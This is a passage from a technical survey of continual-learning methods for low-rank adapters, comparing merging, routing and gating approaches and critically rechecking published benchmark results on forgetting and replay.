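A constraint is probably too loose if the model learns new tasks well but its scores on old tasks then fall, and the overlap between adapters is well above chance. Detecting the fall requires some old test examples. If the developer no longer has them, a short pilot sequence can substitute. O'Neill and colleagues tried several penalty weights on five calibration facts and chose 0.005 because it reduced overlap without lowering accuracy. Wang and colleagues used 0.5, a hundred times as much, for O-LoRA's short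 sequences, so a published value may be far from suitable for a different model or kind of data.

If scores on earlier tasks fall even though the adapters already overlap very little, a larger λ₁ is unlikely to help. InfLoRA or a separate adapter for each task is then a better option.

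## Task labels in training and in use

O-LoRA and InfLoRA add all their adapters together, so they don't need a task label in use, but training them requires knowing where one task ends and the next begins.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that O-LoRA needs task labels during training, and they leave training without them to future work. Liang and Li's InfLoRA depends even more on task boundaries, because it needs a task's inputs both before and after training on that task. A developer who receives examples one at a time cannot use InfLoRA without first collecting a batch and treating it as a task.

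For use without labels, the developer can either combine everything into one model or keep a library of adapters and select from it.

### One merged adapter

Even after merging, O-LoRA needs its old factors for the next task's penalty. Qiao and Mahdavi (2026), in *Merge before Forget*, remove this need with a method called SLAO, which keeps a single adapter of fixed size. The first task trains an ordinary adapter. For each later task i, the developer takes three steps:

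1. Replace the rows of the previous input matrix Aᵢ₋₁ with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace, and use them as the starting value of Aᵢ.
2. Start Bᵢ from Bᵢ₋₁, and train both factors on the new task.
3. Keep Aᵢ as the merged input matrix, and move the merged output matrix B̄ part of the way toward Bᵢ:

B̄ᵢ = B̄ᵢ₋₁ + (1/√i)(Bᵢ − B̄ᵢ₋₁)

The model then uses W + B̄ᵢAᵢ until the next task arrives. The developer stores one input matrix and two output matrices, regardless of how many tasks there have been. The model runs with B̄ᵢ, and training on the next task starts from Bᵢ.

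The first step, which Qiao and Mahdavi call orthogonal initialization, does not separate tasks. If the old rows are (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the new ones are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which span the same plane. O-LoRA's input-side penalty would instead push the new adapter toward (0, 0, 1). The step also changes the adapter's effect unless B is adjusted. With a single old row (2, 0), the new row is (1, 0), so keeping B unchanged halves the update before training begins.

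The merging rule strongly favors recent tasks. After four tasks, B̄ consists of 50% B₄, 29% B₃, 15% B₂ and 6% B₁. After fifteen, the direct share of B₁ is below 0.1%. Early tasks survive mainly because each output matrix starts from the one before, so SLAO is close to training one adapter throughout and averaging its output matrices along the way. Qiao and Mahdavi's results on Llama-2-7B-chat fit this description. The scores are averages over several task orders:

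| Method | Short classification sequences | 15 classification tasks | SuperNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter trained throughout | 76.0 | 68.7 | 22.6 |
| O-LoRA | 77.2 | 73.5 | 25.9 |
| InfLoRA | 79.6 | 69.8 | 19.3 |
| SLAO, but with a fresh start for each task | 65.7 | 59.6 | 31.1 |
| SLAO | 80.4 | 74.8 | 37.2 |
| Joint training on all tasks | 80.9 | 78.1 | 45.2 |

Starting each task afresh lowers scores by 15 points on both kinds of classification sequence. Making the rows perpendicular matters less. A variant that trains both factors and merges only B, apparently without making the rows perpendicular, scored 80.1, 74.3 and 33.8.

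The baselines' SuperNI scores should be read with some caution. In Liang and Li's own runs on Llama-2-7B, InfLoRA scored about 40 to 43, roughly twice its score here. Qiao and Mahdavi attribute the low score to a memory threshold that needs manual tuning, so better tuning might close much of the gap.

Averaging output matrices also assumes that their columns correspond. Suppose two adapters compute the same update but have their two directions in opposite order, so that one has output columns (b₁, b₂) and input rows (a₁, a₂), and the other has (b₂, b₁) and (a₂, a₁). Averaging the output matrices gives two identical columns, and the merged adapter no longer computes the original update. Starting each adapter from the last one makes a complete swap unlikely, but the directions can still rotate during training.

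Singh, Zaki and colleagues (2026), in *Making LoRA Identifiable*, address this with a method called SOAR. It keeps the rows of A perpendicular and of length one throughout training, then rotates the old output matrix to match the new one as closely as possible. Each old column then keeps a share γ of the merged column:

γ = max(c, 0) · exp(−δ/τ)

Here c is the cosine between the old and new columns, δ is the squared distance between them divided by the old column's squared length, and τ is 0.5. For an old column (1, 0) and a new column (1, 0.5), c is 0.89, δ is 0.25 and γ is 0.54, so the old column makes up a little over half of the merged column. If the new column is (0, 1), γ is zero and the merged column contains none of the old one.

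On Qwen3-8B, SOAR scored 89.5, 71.0 and 51.6 on versions of the same three benchmarks, compared with 86.0, 68.5 and 47.8 for SLAO. Most of the reduction in forgetting came from the column-by-column shares. On SuperNI, rotation improved backward transfer from −5.10 to −4.58, and the shares improved it by another 1.67 points.

SOAR's weakness is that it chooses the rotation from the output matrices alone. The rotated old columns are then used with the new A, so they reproduce the old behavior only if the same rotation also brings the old A close to the new one. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that SOAR cannot recover information once training has overwritten it. Similarly, if a customer asks a company to delete their data, the company cannot subtract that customer's contribution from a merged adapter unless it has kept a separate record of it.

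### A library with a router

Liu and colleagues keep the adapters separate. CoDe-LoRA trains one adapter per task, called an expert, and a shared adapter that accumulates what the tasks have in common. After each task, it removes from the shared adapter's new update any part that lies in the output directions already in use, then combines the rest with the old shared update:

W_shared ← √((t−1)/t) · W_shared + (1/√t) · ΔW_new

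Multiplying these factors together gives each task's new part the same weight, 1/√t, after t tasks. After four tasks, each part is scaled to half its original size. SLAO's rule, by contrast, gives the latest task the most weight.

A router then chooses an adapter for each input. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe in their method section, it works as follows:

1. After training on a task, pick 10 of its training examples at random.
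2. Run them through the base model without any adapter, average the resulting embeddings (vectors that represent the texts), and scale the average to length one. This is the task's prototype.
3. In use, compute the new input's embedding with the same base model, and take its cosine with every prototype.
4. If the highest cosine exceeds 0.75, run the base model with that task's expert. Otherwise, run it with the shared adapter.

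The base model never changes, so old prototypes stay valid as the library grows. For example, if the prototypes are (1, 0) for reviews and (0.6, 0.8) for news, an input with embedding (0.8, 0.6) has cosines of 0.80 and 0.96 and goes to the news expert. An input with embedding (0.6, −0.8) has cosines of 0.60 and −0.28 and goes to the shared adapter.

Liu and colleagues describe the shared adapter as a safety net for ambiguous or unfamiliar inputs, but the threshold only detects unfamiliar ones. An input at (0.894, 0.447) lies halfway between the two prototypes. Its cosine with both is 0.894, above the threshold of 0.75, so the router picks an expert even though it has no basis for choosing between them. A rule based on the gap between the two highest cosines would detect this case.

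The main experiments used a different router, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), with statistics from 1,000 examples per task. It stores a mean embedding for each task and one covariance matrix for all of them, which describes how embeddings vary within a task. Directions that vary widely within every task then count for less. On T5-large, the two routers compare as follows, where the points lost are relative to always using the correct expert:

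| Router | Misrouted, 4 tasks | Points lost | Misrouted, 15 tasks | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with prototypes | 2.03% | 1.43 | 10.07% | 4.74 |
| LDA | 0.15% | 0.10 | 1.24% | 0.20 |

Routing errors occur mostly between similar tasks. The cosine router sent 22.7% of MNLI's inputs to the expert for RTE and 13.0% to the expert for CB. All three tasks use the same instruction and involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. The number of examples also affects accuracy, but less than the type of router does. On the 15-task sequence, LDA chose the correct expert for 94.2% of inputs with 10 examples per task, while the cosine router reached 93.3% with 100.

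The shared adapter did little as a fallback. With LDA, it answered at most 0.3% of inputs. With the cosine router it answered more, but its gains were smaller than the losses from routing errors, and the best threshold on development data was one at which it was never used. The shared adapter does do better than the routed expert on some inputs, and always choosing the better of the two would gain 4.7 to 9.5 points, but none of the selection rules that Liu and colleagues tried could achieve this gain. On classification tasks, the full method instead combines the two adapters' scores for each possible answer. The tests of the fallback and selection rules used inputs from the trained tasks, so the fallback may still be useful for requests unlike any of them.

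### Frozen experts and wrong answers

On TRACE, CoDe-LoRA's backward transfer, which measures the change in performance on earlier tasks rather than whether the answers are correct, was 0.0 for all three models tested. This is expected if the router makes no new mistakes, because an expert's weights never change after it is trained on its own task.

Suppose a task's own expert answers 90% of its inputs correctly, the wrong expert answers 40% correctly, and the router sends 10% of the inputs to the wrong expert. The task then scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85%. If the router makes the same mistakes just after training on the task and at the end of the sequence, both scores are 85% and backward transfer is zero, even though misrouting lowers each score by five points.

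Now suppose the mistakes begin only after a similar task is added to the library. The old task's score falls from 90% to 85%, a backward transfer of −5 points, even though the old expert's weights have not changed. Adding a task to a library can therefore cause forgetting through the router alone. A developer can measure the router's effect separately by scoring each task twice, once with the router and once with the correct expert chosen by hand.

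### What the library costs

On T5-large, the experts total 9.4 million parameters after four tasks and 35.4 million after fifteen, or 4.8% of the model's size. At that rate, 100 tasks would add about 32%. O-LoRA stores just as much during training because it keeps its old factors, but the deployed model doesn't need them, whereas a library must keep its experts for as long as it is in use.

CoDe-LoRA is also slower in use. In a run over four tasks, it took an average of 43.1 seconds to evaluate one test set, about 1.4 times as long as the 30.1 seconds O-LoRA took. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to rebuilding the state in which each expert was trained, which CoDe-LoRA does so that it can store only the experts. Storing those states would probably save time but take more space.

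In return, experts can be replaced or deleted one at a time. This is easiest if they were trained independently, because rebuilding CoDe-LoRA's shared adapter uses all the experts.

### Learned gates: GainLoRA

Liang and Li chose an approach between merging and routing. In GainLoRA, every adapter stays available, and a small network called a gate decides how strongly each one acts on a given prompt x:

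Wh + Σᵢ gᵢ(x)BᵢAᵢh

Each gate takes the average of the prompt's token embeddings, passes it through three layers, and turns the resulting number b into a weight between 0 and 1:

g = |2 · sigmoid(b) − 1|

This weight is zero when b = 0. The new gate should output zero for prompts from old tasks, but the developer no longer has those prompts to train on. Liang and Li solve this by applying gradient projection memory, the method described earlier for storing input directions, to the gate's layers. Before training, they remove the part of the last layer's weights that lies along old inputs, so b starts at zero for old prompts. During training, they remove the same kind of part from every update to the gate. Each new gate also copies the previous gate's earlier layers, which keeps the stored directions valid.

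For example, suppose the last layer receives (1, 0) for old prompts and (0.6, 0.8) for new ones, and its random starting weights are (0.3, 0.5). Projection changes the weights to (0, 0.5). The gate is then 0 on old prompts and 0.20 on new ones. If training raises the second weight to 5, the gate rises to 0.96 on new prompts and stays at 0 on old ones, whatever the new adapter has learned.

The gate works less well when tasks are similar. If the new prompts give (0.995, 0.1), the same weights open it only to 0.24. If they give (1, 0), it cannot open at all. The orthogonality dilemma therefore applies to the gates, but a gate only has to distinguish the prompts, and the adapter can use the same directions as earlier adapters.

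GainLoRA's gates also avoid the input drift that affects InfLoRA's memory, because they read token embeddings, which stay frozen.

Liang and Li tested the constraints by removing them. These are the final average scores on the first SuperNI order with Llama-2-7B:

| Gates | O-LoRA adapters | InfLoRA adapters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.37 | 42.93 |
| No constraints | 34.48 | 49.10 |
| Constrained start only | 33.74 | 48.52 |
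| Constrained updates only | 44.02 | 50.48 |
| Both constraints | 51.10 | 51.27 |

With O-LoRA's adapters, unconstrained gates perform worse than no gates, so adding gates is not enough to prevent forgetting. Most of the improvement comes from projecting the gates' updates. InfLoRA's adapters benefit even from unconstrained gates, probably because these adapters already respond less to old inputs.

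A developer cannot merge gated adapters into W because their weights change with each prompt. The extra computation is only 0.5% for a 128-token input on Llama-2-7B. This matches the computation for fifteen rank-4 adapters, so it should grow with the number of tasks. Each gate on this model adds about 0.41 million trainable parameters, compared with 2.10 million for an O-LoRA adapter.

Gates helped much less in Singh and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, where GainLoRA beat O-LoRA by 0.2 points on the long classification sequence and 2.1 on SuperNI. They describe GainLoRA's gates as scaling factors specific to each task and don't mention that the weights depend on the prompt, so their version may differ from the original. If it doesn't, the benefit of gating must depend heavily on the model and training settings.

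### A stream without clean boundaries

SLAO, SOAR and CoDe-LoRA, all published in 2026, still assume that someone has divided the training data into tasks. Each method does something different at the boundary:

| Method | At the end of a task | For an unlabeled input |
|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | Freeze the adapter and add it to the penalty | Apply all adapters |
| InfLoRA | Update the memory of inputs | Apply all adapters |
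| SLAO | Average the output matrices | Apply the merged adapter |
| CoDe-LoRA | Freeze the expert and store routing statistics | Choose an expert or the shared adapter |
| GainLoRA | Freeze the adapter and gate, and update the gate's memory | Weight all adapters |

A company might fine-tune a support model every week on that week's conversations, which mix billing questions with technical faults. It first has to decide what counts as a task. Treating each week as one task is simplest but works badly with a prototype router. If billing questions have the embedding (1, 0) and technical ones (0, 1), a first week that is half billing has the prototype (0.71, 0.71), and a second week that is 60% billing has the prototype (0.83, 0.55). Every billing question then goes to the second week's expert, with a cosine of 0.83. Technical questions reach at most 0.71, which is too low for either expert,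 so they all go to the shared adapter. The first week's expert receives no questions.

Sorting the conversations by topic would give cleaner prototypes, but it would require labels during training instead of during use. Someone would have to label the conversations or train a classifier to do it, and rare topics may take weeks to accumulate enough examples.

With a merged adapter, the company also has to decide how often to start a new round. After four weekly rounds of SLAO, the last week's output matrix has a weight of 50%. With daily rounds over the same four weeks, the last week's seven output matrices have a combined weight of 79%. How the company divides the data into rounds can therefore change the amount of forgetting, even when the data and their order stay the same.

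When a topic returns, the correct answers may have changed. If the refund policy changes in week five, for example, the company wants different answers to old questions, but these methods are designed to preserve the old answers. InfLoRA's new adapter outputs nearly zero on the old inputs, and GainLoRA's new gate stays nearly closed, so neither can easily learn the correction. The company needs a rule for when new data should replace old behavior. With a library, it can retrain or replace the billing expert, provided it has kept enough data to preserve the expert's other answers.

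Some conflicts cannot be resolved from the text. If one client allows refunds for 30 days and another for 14, the same question needs two answers, and no merged adapter, router or gate can select the right one without a label that identifies the client. The company usually already has this label in the customer's account and should put it in the prompt or use it to select the adapter directly.

A program could also place task boundaries automatically, for instance by starting a new adapter whenever the training loss jumps. This might detect a new product or language, but it would miss gradual changes, and a steady mixture of topics may produce no jump. The company would also have to choose how large a jump should trigger a new adapter, and a single batch of unusual conversations could create an unnecessary one.

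## Measuring forgetting on task sequences

Most tests of orthogonal adapters use one of three task sequences: four text classification tasks, a longer sequence of 15 tasks, or TRACE. The dataset names match across papers, but the amount of training, test sizes and scoring rules often differ, so two papers can report quite different scores for the same method on what looks like the same test.

### The three sequences

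The short sequence draws on five datasets: news topics (AG News), Amazon and Yelp reviews, topics of Wikipedia texts (DBpedia) and topics of questions (Yahoo). In the O-LoRA paper, Wang and colleagues list all five, but their three task orders leave out Yelp:

- Order 1: DBpedia, Amazon, Yahoo, AG News
- Order 2: DBpedia, Amazon, AG News, Yahoo
- Order 3: Yahoo, Amazon, AG News, DBpedia

Amazon comes second in every order, so the sequences never test how well a method learns it last or retains it after learning it first. Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2026) use the same orders in *Sculpting Subspaces* and call them a five-task benchmark.

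The long sequence adds Yelp, IMDB film reviews and nine datasets from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. All 15 datasets count equally in the average, so the tiny CB dataset counts as much as MNLI. A 15-point change on CB alone moves the average by one point.

Papers also differ in how much training data they report. Wang and colleagues report 1,000 training examples per task for the long sequence. Nayak and colleagues, who say they follow the same protocol, report 1,000 per class. DBpedia has 14 classes, so its training set would have 1,000 examples by the first description and 14,000 by the second.

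In the paper on TRACE, the mixed eight-task sequence described earlier, Wang and colleagues explain that instruction-tuning collections already contained the older classification datasets, so a model may already know those tasks before the sequence begins. They test each task on 2,000 examples and use one fixed task order. *SAE-FD* (2026) uses 500 test examples per task, which raises the 95% margin of error for an accuracy near 50% from about 2.2 points to about 4.4. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) adds a second task order and trains on versions of the datasets with written-out reasoning.

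The scoring rules penalize formatting errors more on some tasks than on others. In *SAE-FD*, an arithmetic answer must match the reference exactly, while a science answer only has to start with the right letter. If later training taught a model to add an explanation after each answer, its arithmetic score would fall sharply while its science score stayed the same.

### O-LoRA's results in 2023

Wang and colleagues reported the following average accuracies for T5-large, each averaged over three task orders:

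| Method | 4 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter reused for all tasks | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| New adapter per task, no penalty | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| Replay | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| LFPT5 | 72.7 | 69.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| Separate model per task | 70.0 | 78.1 |
| Joint training on all tasks | 80.0 | 76.5 |

LFPT5 trains a soft prompt, a set of vectors placed before the input, and has the model generate examples of old tasks for replay.

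The orthogonality penalty added 9.4 points on four tasks and 8.4 on fifteen. Giving each task a new adapter and freezing the old ones apparently added much more, 22.7 and 59.6 points over a single reused adapter. But the reused adapter's score of 1.6 on fifteen tasks is too low for forgetting to explain. Guessing among the permitted labels would average about 37% on those tasks, so the model must usually have given answers outside the permitted labels.

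The reused adapter also failed on the task it had just been trained on. Its average score in order 5 was 0.6%, so its 15 scores add up to less than 10 points, and its score on Yahoo, the last task, must have been below 10%. Nayak and colleagues' method reached 69.8% on Yahoo when that task came last. Training itself had probably broken down. Liu and colleagues later found that methods with a single shared adapter diverged on Llama-2-7B and Qwen3.5-4B at a learning rate of 0.001, the rate that the O-LoRA paper used for T5. With a lower rate, the reused adapter might have been a far stronger baseline.

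Wang and colleagues also compared O-LoRA with joint training on models of different sizes, using the short sequence. O-LoRA scored below joint training by 3.8 points on T5-base, 4.2 on T5-large, 1.3 on T5-XL and 1.0 on LLaMA-7B. They conclude that larger models resist forgetting better. That may be right, but the paper reports only final averages, which also depend on how well the model first learned each task.

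### Reruns on newer models

In the CoDe-LoRA paper, Liu and colleagues report new runs on Llama-2-7B and two more recent models from Alibaba, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3.5-4B. They trained every method for one pass over each task's data, in batches of 64 examples. The table includes CLoRA, which constrains the subspace of a single shared adapter, and N-LoRA, the method described earlier that favors sparse updates. The rows for separate adapters come from a version of CoDe-LoRA with a router but no shared adapter. The TRACE column gives the final average.

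| Model | Method | 4 tasks | 15 tasks | TRACE | BWT on TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | CLoRA | 78.0 | 67.8 | 45.3 | −6.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | O-LoRA | 77.0 | 67.8 | 44.2 | −3.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | N-LoRA | 73.9 | 57.4 | 44.0 | −1.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | Separate adapters, routed | 81.1 | 73.7 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | CLoRA | 68.0 | 61.6 | 39.8 | −10.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | O-LoRA | 70.7 | 64.0 | 41.3 | −5.2 |
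| Qwen3-0.6B | N-LoRA | 65.9 | 58.9 | 41.8 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Separate adapters, routed | 77.3 | 70.2 | 52.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | CLoRA | 80.7 | 82.1 | 60.8 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | O-LoRA | 80.4 | 83.3 | 60.2 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | N-LoRA | 79.0 | 81.6 | 58.4 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Separate adapters, routed | 81.7 | 84.9 | 64.2 | 0.0 |

Separate adapters lead in every column, but on Qwen3.5-4B O-LoRA trails them by only 1.3 points on four tasks and 1.6 on fifteen. A developer with similar classification tasks might accept that gap to get a single merged model that needs no router. On TRACE the gap is 4.0 points, which is harder to accept. Adding CoDe-LoRA's shared adapter to the separate ones raised classification scores by another 0.2 to 2.8 points and made almost no difference on TRACE.

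The gaps on Qwen3-0.6B are larger, at 6.6, 6.2 and 10.9 points, but Liu and colleagues trained the separate adapters there at a learning rate of 0.001 and the shared-adapter methods at 0.0001. They did this because neither rate worked well for both. At 0.001, a single reused adapter ended the long sequence with an average of 10.5 and a backward transfer of −62. At 0.0001, the separate adapters could not learn the smallest datasets, and their average fell from 71.2 to 59.5, below O-LoRA's 64.0. It's reasonable to give each method a rate that suits it, but the choice of rate mattered more here than the choice of method. All the methods used the same rate on Qwen3.5-4B, so the comparison there is cleaner.

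### Separating poor learning from forgetting

A low final average can mean that the model forgot its tasks or that it never learned them well. If a paper reports both the final average and backward transfer, a reader can work out which. Let N be the average score on each task just after its own round:

N = (1/T) Σⱼ R(j, j)

The final average differs from N only by the later changes in the first T−1 tasks, so

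ACC = N + ((T−1)/T) · BWT

For O-LoRA on Qwen3.5-4B, T is 8, the final average is 60.2 and backward transfer is −1.3. This gives N = 60.2 + (7/8) × 1.3 = 61.3. The same calculation for the other TRACE results gives these new-task scores:

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLoRA | 50.6 | 49.1 | 64.3 |
| O-LoRA | 47.4 | 45.9 | 61.3 |
| N-LoRA | 45.4 | 45.6 | 59.6 |
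| Separate adapters, routed | 50.0 | 52.2 | 64.2 |

On Qwen3.5-4B, O-LoRA trails separate adapters by 4.0 points, of which forgetting accounts for only 1.1. The other 2.9 points were already missing right after training on each task, so O-LoRA would also have to learn the tasks better to catch up.

CLoRA, by contrast, learned new tasks about as well as separate adapters did on Llama-2-7B and Qwen3.5-4B, but forgetting then lowered its average by 5.3 and 3.5 points, respectively. Its final TRACE scores are still slightly higher than O-LoRA's on both models, so a reader who compared only backward transfer would choose O-LoRA despite its lower final scores.

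### Checking a published table

Two of Wang and colleagues' claims about O-LoRA don't match their own results. They write that it improves on LFPT5 by "over 24%" on the short sequence, but their table shows 75.8 against 72.7, a gain of 3.1 points. That is a relative gain of 4.3%, and even as a reduction in errors, from 27.3% to 24.2%, it is only 11%. They also write that O-LoRA wins on all the short orders, but LFPT5 scores higher on order 3, by 77.9 to 76.3. On the long sequence, O-LoRA leads by 0.4 points on average but scores lower on order 5.

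Reference scores also need checking. In the 2023 table, the separate models' average on the short sequence is almost certainly too low, at 70.0, ten points below joint training. Liu and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of the same tasks, also on T5-large, and got 81.4 when they always applied the correct one. In Nayak and colleagues' run on order 1, the scores just after each round average 79.0. Wang and colleagues take O-LoRA's 5.8-point lead over their separate models as evidence that it uses knowledge from earlier tasks. But O-LoRA scores 5.6 points below Liu and colleagues' 81.4, so the comparison no longer supports that claim. On the long sequence, the two separate-model references agree well, at 78.1 and 77.5.

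Many baseline rows are copied from earlier papers rather than rerun. *Is Parameter Collision Hindering Continual Learning in LLMs?* (Yang, Ning and colleagues, 2024), which introduced N-LoRA, reprints the baselines from the O-LoRA paper, as a copying error shows. The reused-adapter baseline originally scored 2.3, 0.6 and 1.9 on the three long orders, for an average of 1.6. The N-LoRA paper lists the three scores as 0.6, 1.9 and 1.6. It omits the first score, shifts the other two one column to the left, and puts the average in the column for order 6. Liu and colleagues print the same three wrong scores in their T5 table, with a recalculated average of 1.4.

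That slip is harmless, since the baseline scores very poorly either way. Copying scores is a bigger problem when the new method gets more training than the old one. Yang and colleagues trained N-LoRA for ten passes in batches of 32, but the O-LoRA scores they copied come from one pass in batches of 64, so N-LoRA took about 20 times as many training steps on the same dataset. N-LoRA's penalty weight also varied by task order, from 0.4 to 1.8. With T5-large, its published scores were 78.8 and 72.4, about three points above O-LoRA on both sequences.

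N-LoRA's lead disappears when both methods get the same training. On Llama-2-7B, Liu and colleagues measured 73.9 for N-LoRA and 77.0 for O-LoRA on the short sequence, and 57.4 against 67.8 on the long one. They also reran both on T5-large at rank 10, where O-LoRA was the strongest baseline with 76.4 and 70.4, so N-LoRA can't have scored higher. Perhaps N-LoRA needs longer training to work well, but then a fair test would give O-LoRA ten passes too. The main T5 table in the same paper still has the copied 78.8 and 72.4.

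Task order can decide which method wins. O-LoRA scored 72.3, 64.8 and 71.6 on the three long orders, a range of 7.5 points. (The penalty weights also differed between orders, so the order itself may not explain the whole range.) Nayak and colleagues compare these copied scores with their own method, OSFT, which freezes the strongest directions of each weight matrix and trains the rest:

| Method | Order 4 | Order 5 | Order 6 | Average |
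|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | 72.3 | 64.8 | 71.6 | 69.6 |
| OSFT | 71.6 | 69.6 | 72.7 | 71.3 |
| Difference | −0.7 | +4.8 | +1.1 | +1.7 |

Without order 5, OSFT's lead would be 0.2 points. Three orders are also a tiny sample of the 1.3 trillion possible orders of 15 tasks.

It is often unclear how many times the researchers ran each task order. Wang and colleagues say that all results are averages of three runs, but they also say that the three runs used different task orders. If so, the score for each order comes from a single run. Their tables suggest that the averages still vary. T5-base averages 74.7 on the short sequence in their comparison of models, but between 73.0 and 74.2 in their comparison of ranks. Nayak and colleagues used one fixed seed for their T5 runs, so their 0.1-point lead over O-LoRA on the short sequence is not evidence that their method is better.

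### Recalculating backward transfer

Nayak and colleagues do publish each task's score just after its own round and at the end, which lets a reader check their summary figures. These are their results for OSFT on order 1 with T5-large:

| Task | After its own round | At the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 98.9 | 97.2 | −1.7 |
| Amazon | 53.5 | 46.1 | −7.4 |
| Yahoo | 74.3 | 68.7 | −5.6 |
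| AG News | 89.1 | 89.1 | 0 |

The changes on the three earlier tasks add up to −14.7. The paper's formula divides by T−1, which gives −4.9, but the paper reports −3.7, which is −14.7 divided by T. The 15-task figure of −5.5 also matches division by T, and dividing by T−1 would give −5.9. The TRACE result of −7.1 does use T−1. The mistake makes forgetting look a quarter smaller on the four-task sequence but has little effect on the 15-task one.

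The individual scores also show where it is misleading to call a drop forgetting. On COPA, where the model chooses between two answers, OSFT scored 54.4% after training on the task and 47.0% at the end of the sequence. The 7.4-point drop counts as forgetting, but guessing would score 50%, so the model had barely learned the task.

Checking final average against backward transfer can reveal larger errors. In their TRACE table, Nayak and colleagues give full fine-tuning a final average of 23.0 and a backward transfer of −8.3. These figures imply a new-task score of only 30.3, although models trained on one TRACE task at a time average 57.6. The two figures come from different experiments in the TRACE paper, where Wang and colleagues report a final average of 23.0 with a drop of 19 points for training on 500 examples per task, and 48.7 with a drop of 8.3 points for 5,000.

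The O-LoRA row in the same table (average 41.3, backward transfer −6.2) also matches the TRACE paper's run on 500 examples per task. OSFT scored 48.4. If it trained on the full 5,000 examples, some of its 7.1-point lead probably comes from the extra data, since ten times as much data raised full fine-tuning's score by 25.7 points. OSFT did not forget less than O-LoRA here, so its whole advantage came from learning the tasks better. By the same calculation as before, its new-task score was 54.6 and O-LoRA's was 46.7.

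### Replay and code

Replay is the natural alternative when a developer can keep old data, but published results differ on how well it works. In the 2023 T5 table it scored 57.8 and 54.2, well below O-LoRA and even below new adapters without a penalty. On TRACE it was the best sequential method for all five models that Wang and colleagues tested. The O-LoRA paper does not report how many examples its replay baseline stored, and it describes the baseline as training the whole model in one place and as using LoRA in another. A small buffer or an unsuitable learning rate could explain the weak result.

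Meng (2026), in *Beyond Retention*, argues that replay helps with ordinary language tasks but damages code, where one wrong symbol can break a program. Meng trained Qwen-1.5B on four TRACE tasks in sequence, with a rank-16 adapter and 700 steps per task. The alternative to replay was a method called Orthogonal Subspace Wake-up (OSW). Before each new task, OSW trains briefly on stored examples of old tasks and records the strongest gradient directions. It then removes those directions from the new task's gradients. This is closer to orthogonal gradient descent than to O-LoRA, and since it needs old examples, it has no privacy advantage over replay. The final scores were:

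| Task, in order of training | No protection | Replay | OSW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance detection (C-STANCE) | 63.0 | 76.0 | 61.0 |
| Meeting summaries (MeetingBank) | 29.68 | 33.83 | 26.99 |
| Python completion (Py150) | 10.50 | 8.37 | 10.57 |
| Science questions (ScienceQA) | 73.0 | 67.0 | 73.0 |
| Average | 44.0 | 46.3 | 42.9 |

Replay has the best average, mainly because of its stance detection score, but the worst scores on code and on the newest task. On code, OSW beats replay by 2.2 points but beats unprotected training by only 0.07, so there is no sign that the orthogonal projection protected anything. On the two language tasks, OSW did worse than unprotected training.

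The evidence against replay on code is also weak. Meng lists 400 test examples for this task, so the 2.1-point gap between replay and unprotected training is only about one standard error. The listed test sizes don't quite match the scores either. A single run on 400 examples can't produce an accuracy of 8.37%, and a single run on the 120 examples listed for stance detection can't produce 76.0%. The study covers one task order and does not report seeds. Its appendix still has placeholders for the learning rate and the number of stored examples.

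The TRACE experiments provide a larger test of the same question. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five chat models with and without replay of 10% of the earlier data, and code completion was the fourth of the eight tasks. In the table below, each pair of numbers is the code score just after that round and at the end of the sequence:

| Model | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.580 → 0.512 | 0.543 → 0.550 |
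| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.568 → 0.547 | 0.523 → 0.523 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.577 → 0.482 | 0.525 → 0.551 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.564 → 0.552 | 0.544 → 0.554 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.626 → 0.580 | 0.546 → 0.583 |

The code score fell on every model without replay, but with replay it rose on four of the five models and fell on none. Models trained with replay learned the code task less well at first, by 2 to 8 points. By the end, the score was higher with replay on four of the five models, though on two of them by less than half a point.

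These results make it unlikely that replay generally destroys coding ability. They don't rule out subtler damage, because TRACE scores code by its similarity to the reference, and a line with one wrong bracket still gets most of the credit. Running the completed programs would show whether they still work. The TRACE experiments also changed all the model's weights, so replay could behave differently with a small adapter.

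Neither study compares replay with O-LoRA on equal terms. TRACE's replay run used 5,000 examples per task and its O-LoRA run used 500, so the gap between 55.5 and 41.3 on Llama-2-7B-Chat is weak evidence about which method is better. For now, a developer who is allowed to keep old data should treat replay as the baseline that other methods need to outperform, and test it separately on code if code matters.

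### A minimum protocol

Most of the problems above would disappear if papers reran their baselines and published a score for every task after every round. A developer testing a method on private tasks can do the same on a small scale:

1. Run all methods on the same base model, with the same data, number of training steps and scoring rules. The baselines should include one reused adapter, new adapters with λ₁ = 0, separate adapters with the correct task label, joint training, and replay if the data can be kept. Include the untrained model as well, with a few examples in its prompt. On TRACE this scored 39.5 with Llama-2-7B-Chat, only 1.8 points less than O-LoRA trained on 500 examples per task.
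2. Try at least three learning rates for each method, and give every method the same number of attempts. Choose the settings on a separate pilot sequence, because tuning on the final test tasks uses information that a developer wouldn't have in practice.
3. Use at least three task orders and three seeds per order. Put at least one important task first in one order and last in another. Compare methods on the same order and seed, and report each difference as well as the average.
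4. For each task, report the score before training, just after its own round and at the end, along with the number of test examples and the score for guessing. State the divisor used for backward transfer.
5. Count invalid answers separately from wrong ones. If an old task's score collapses because the model has started answering in the wrong format, a clearer prompt may recover much of it.

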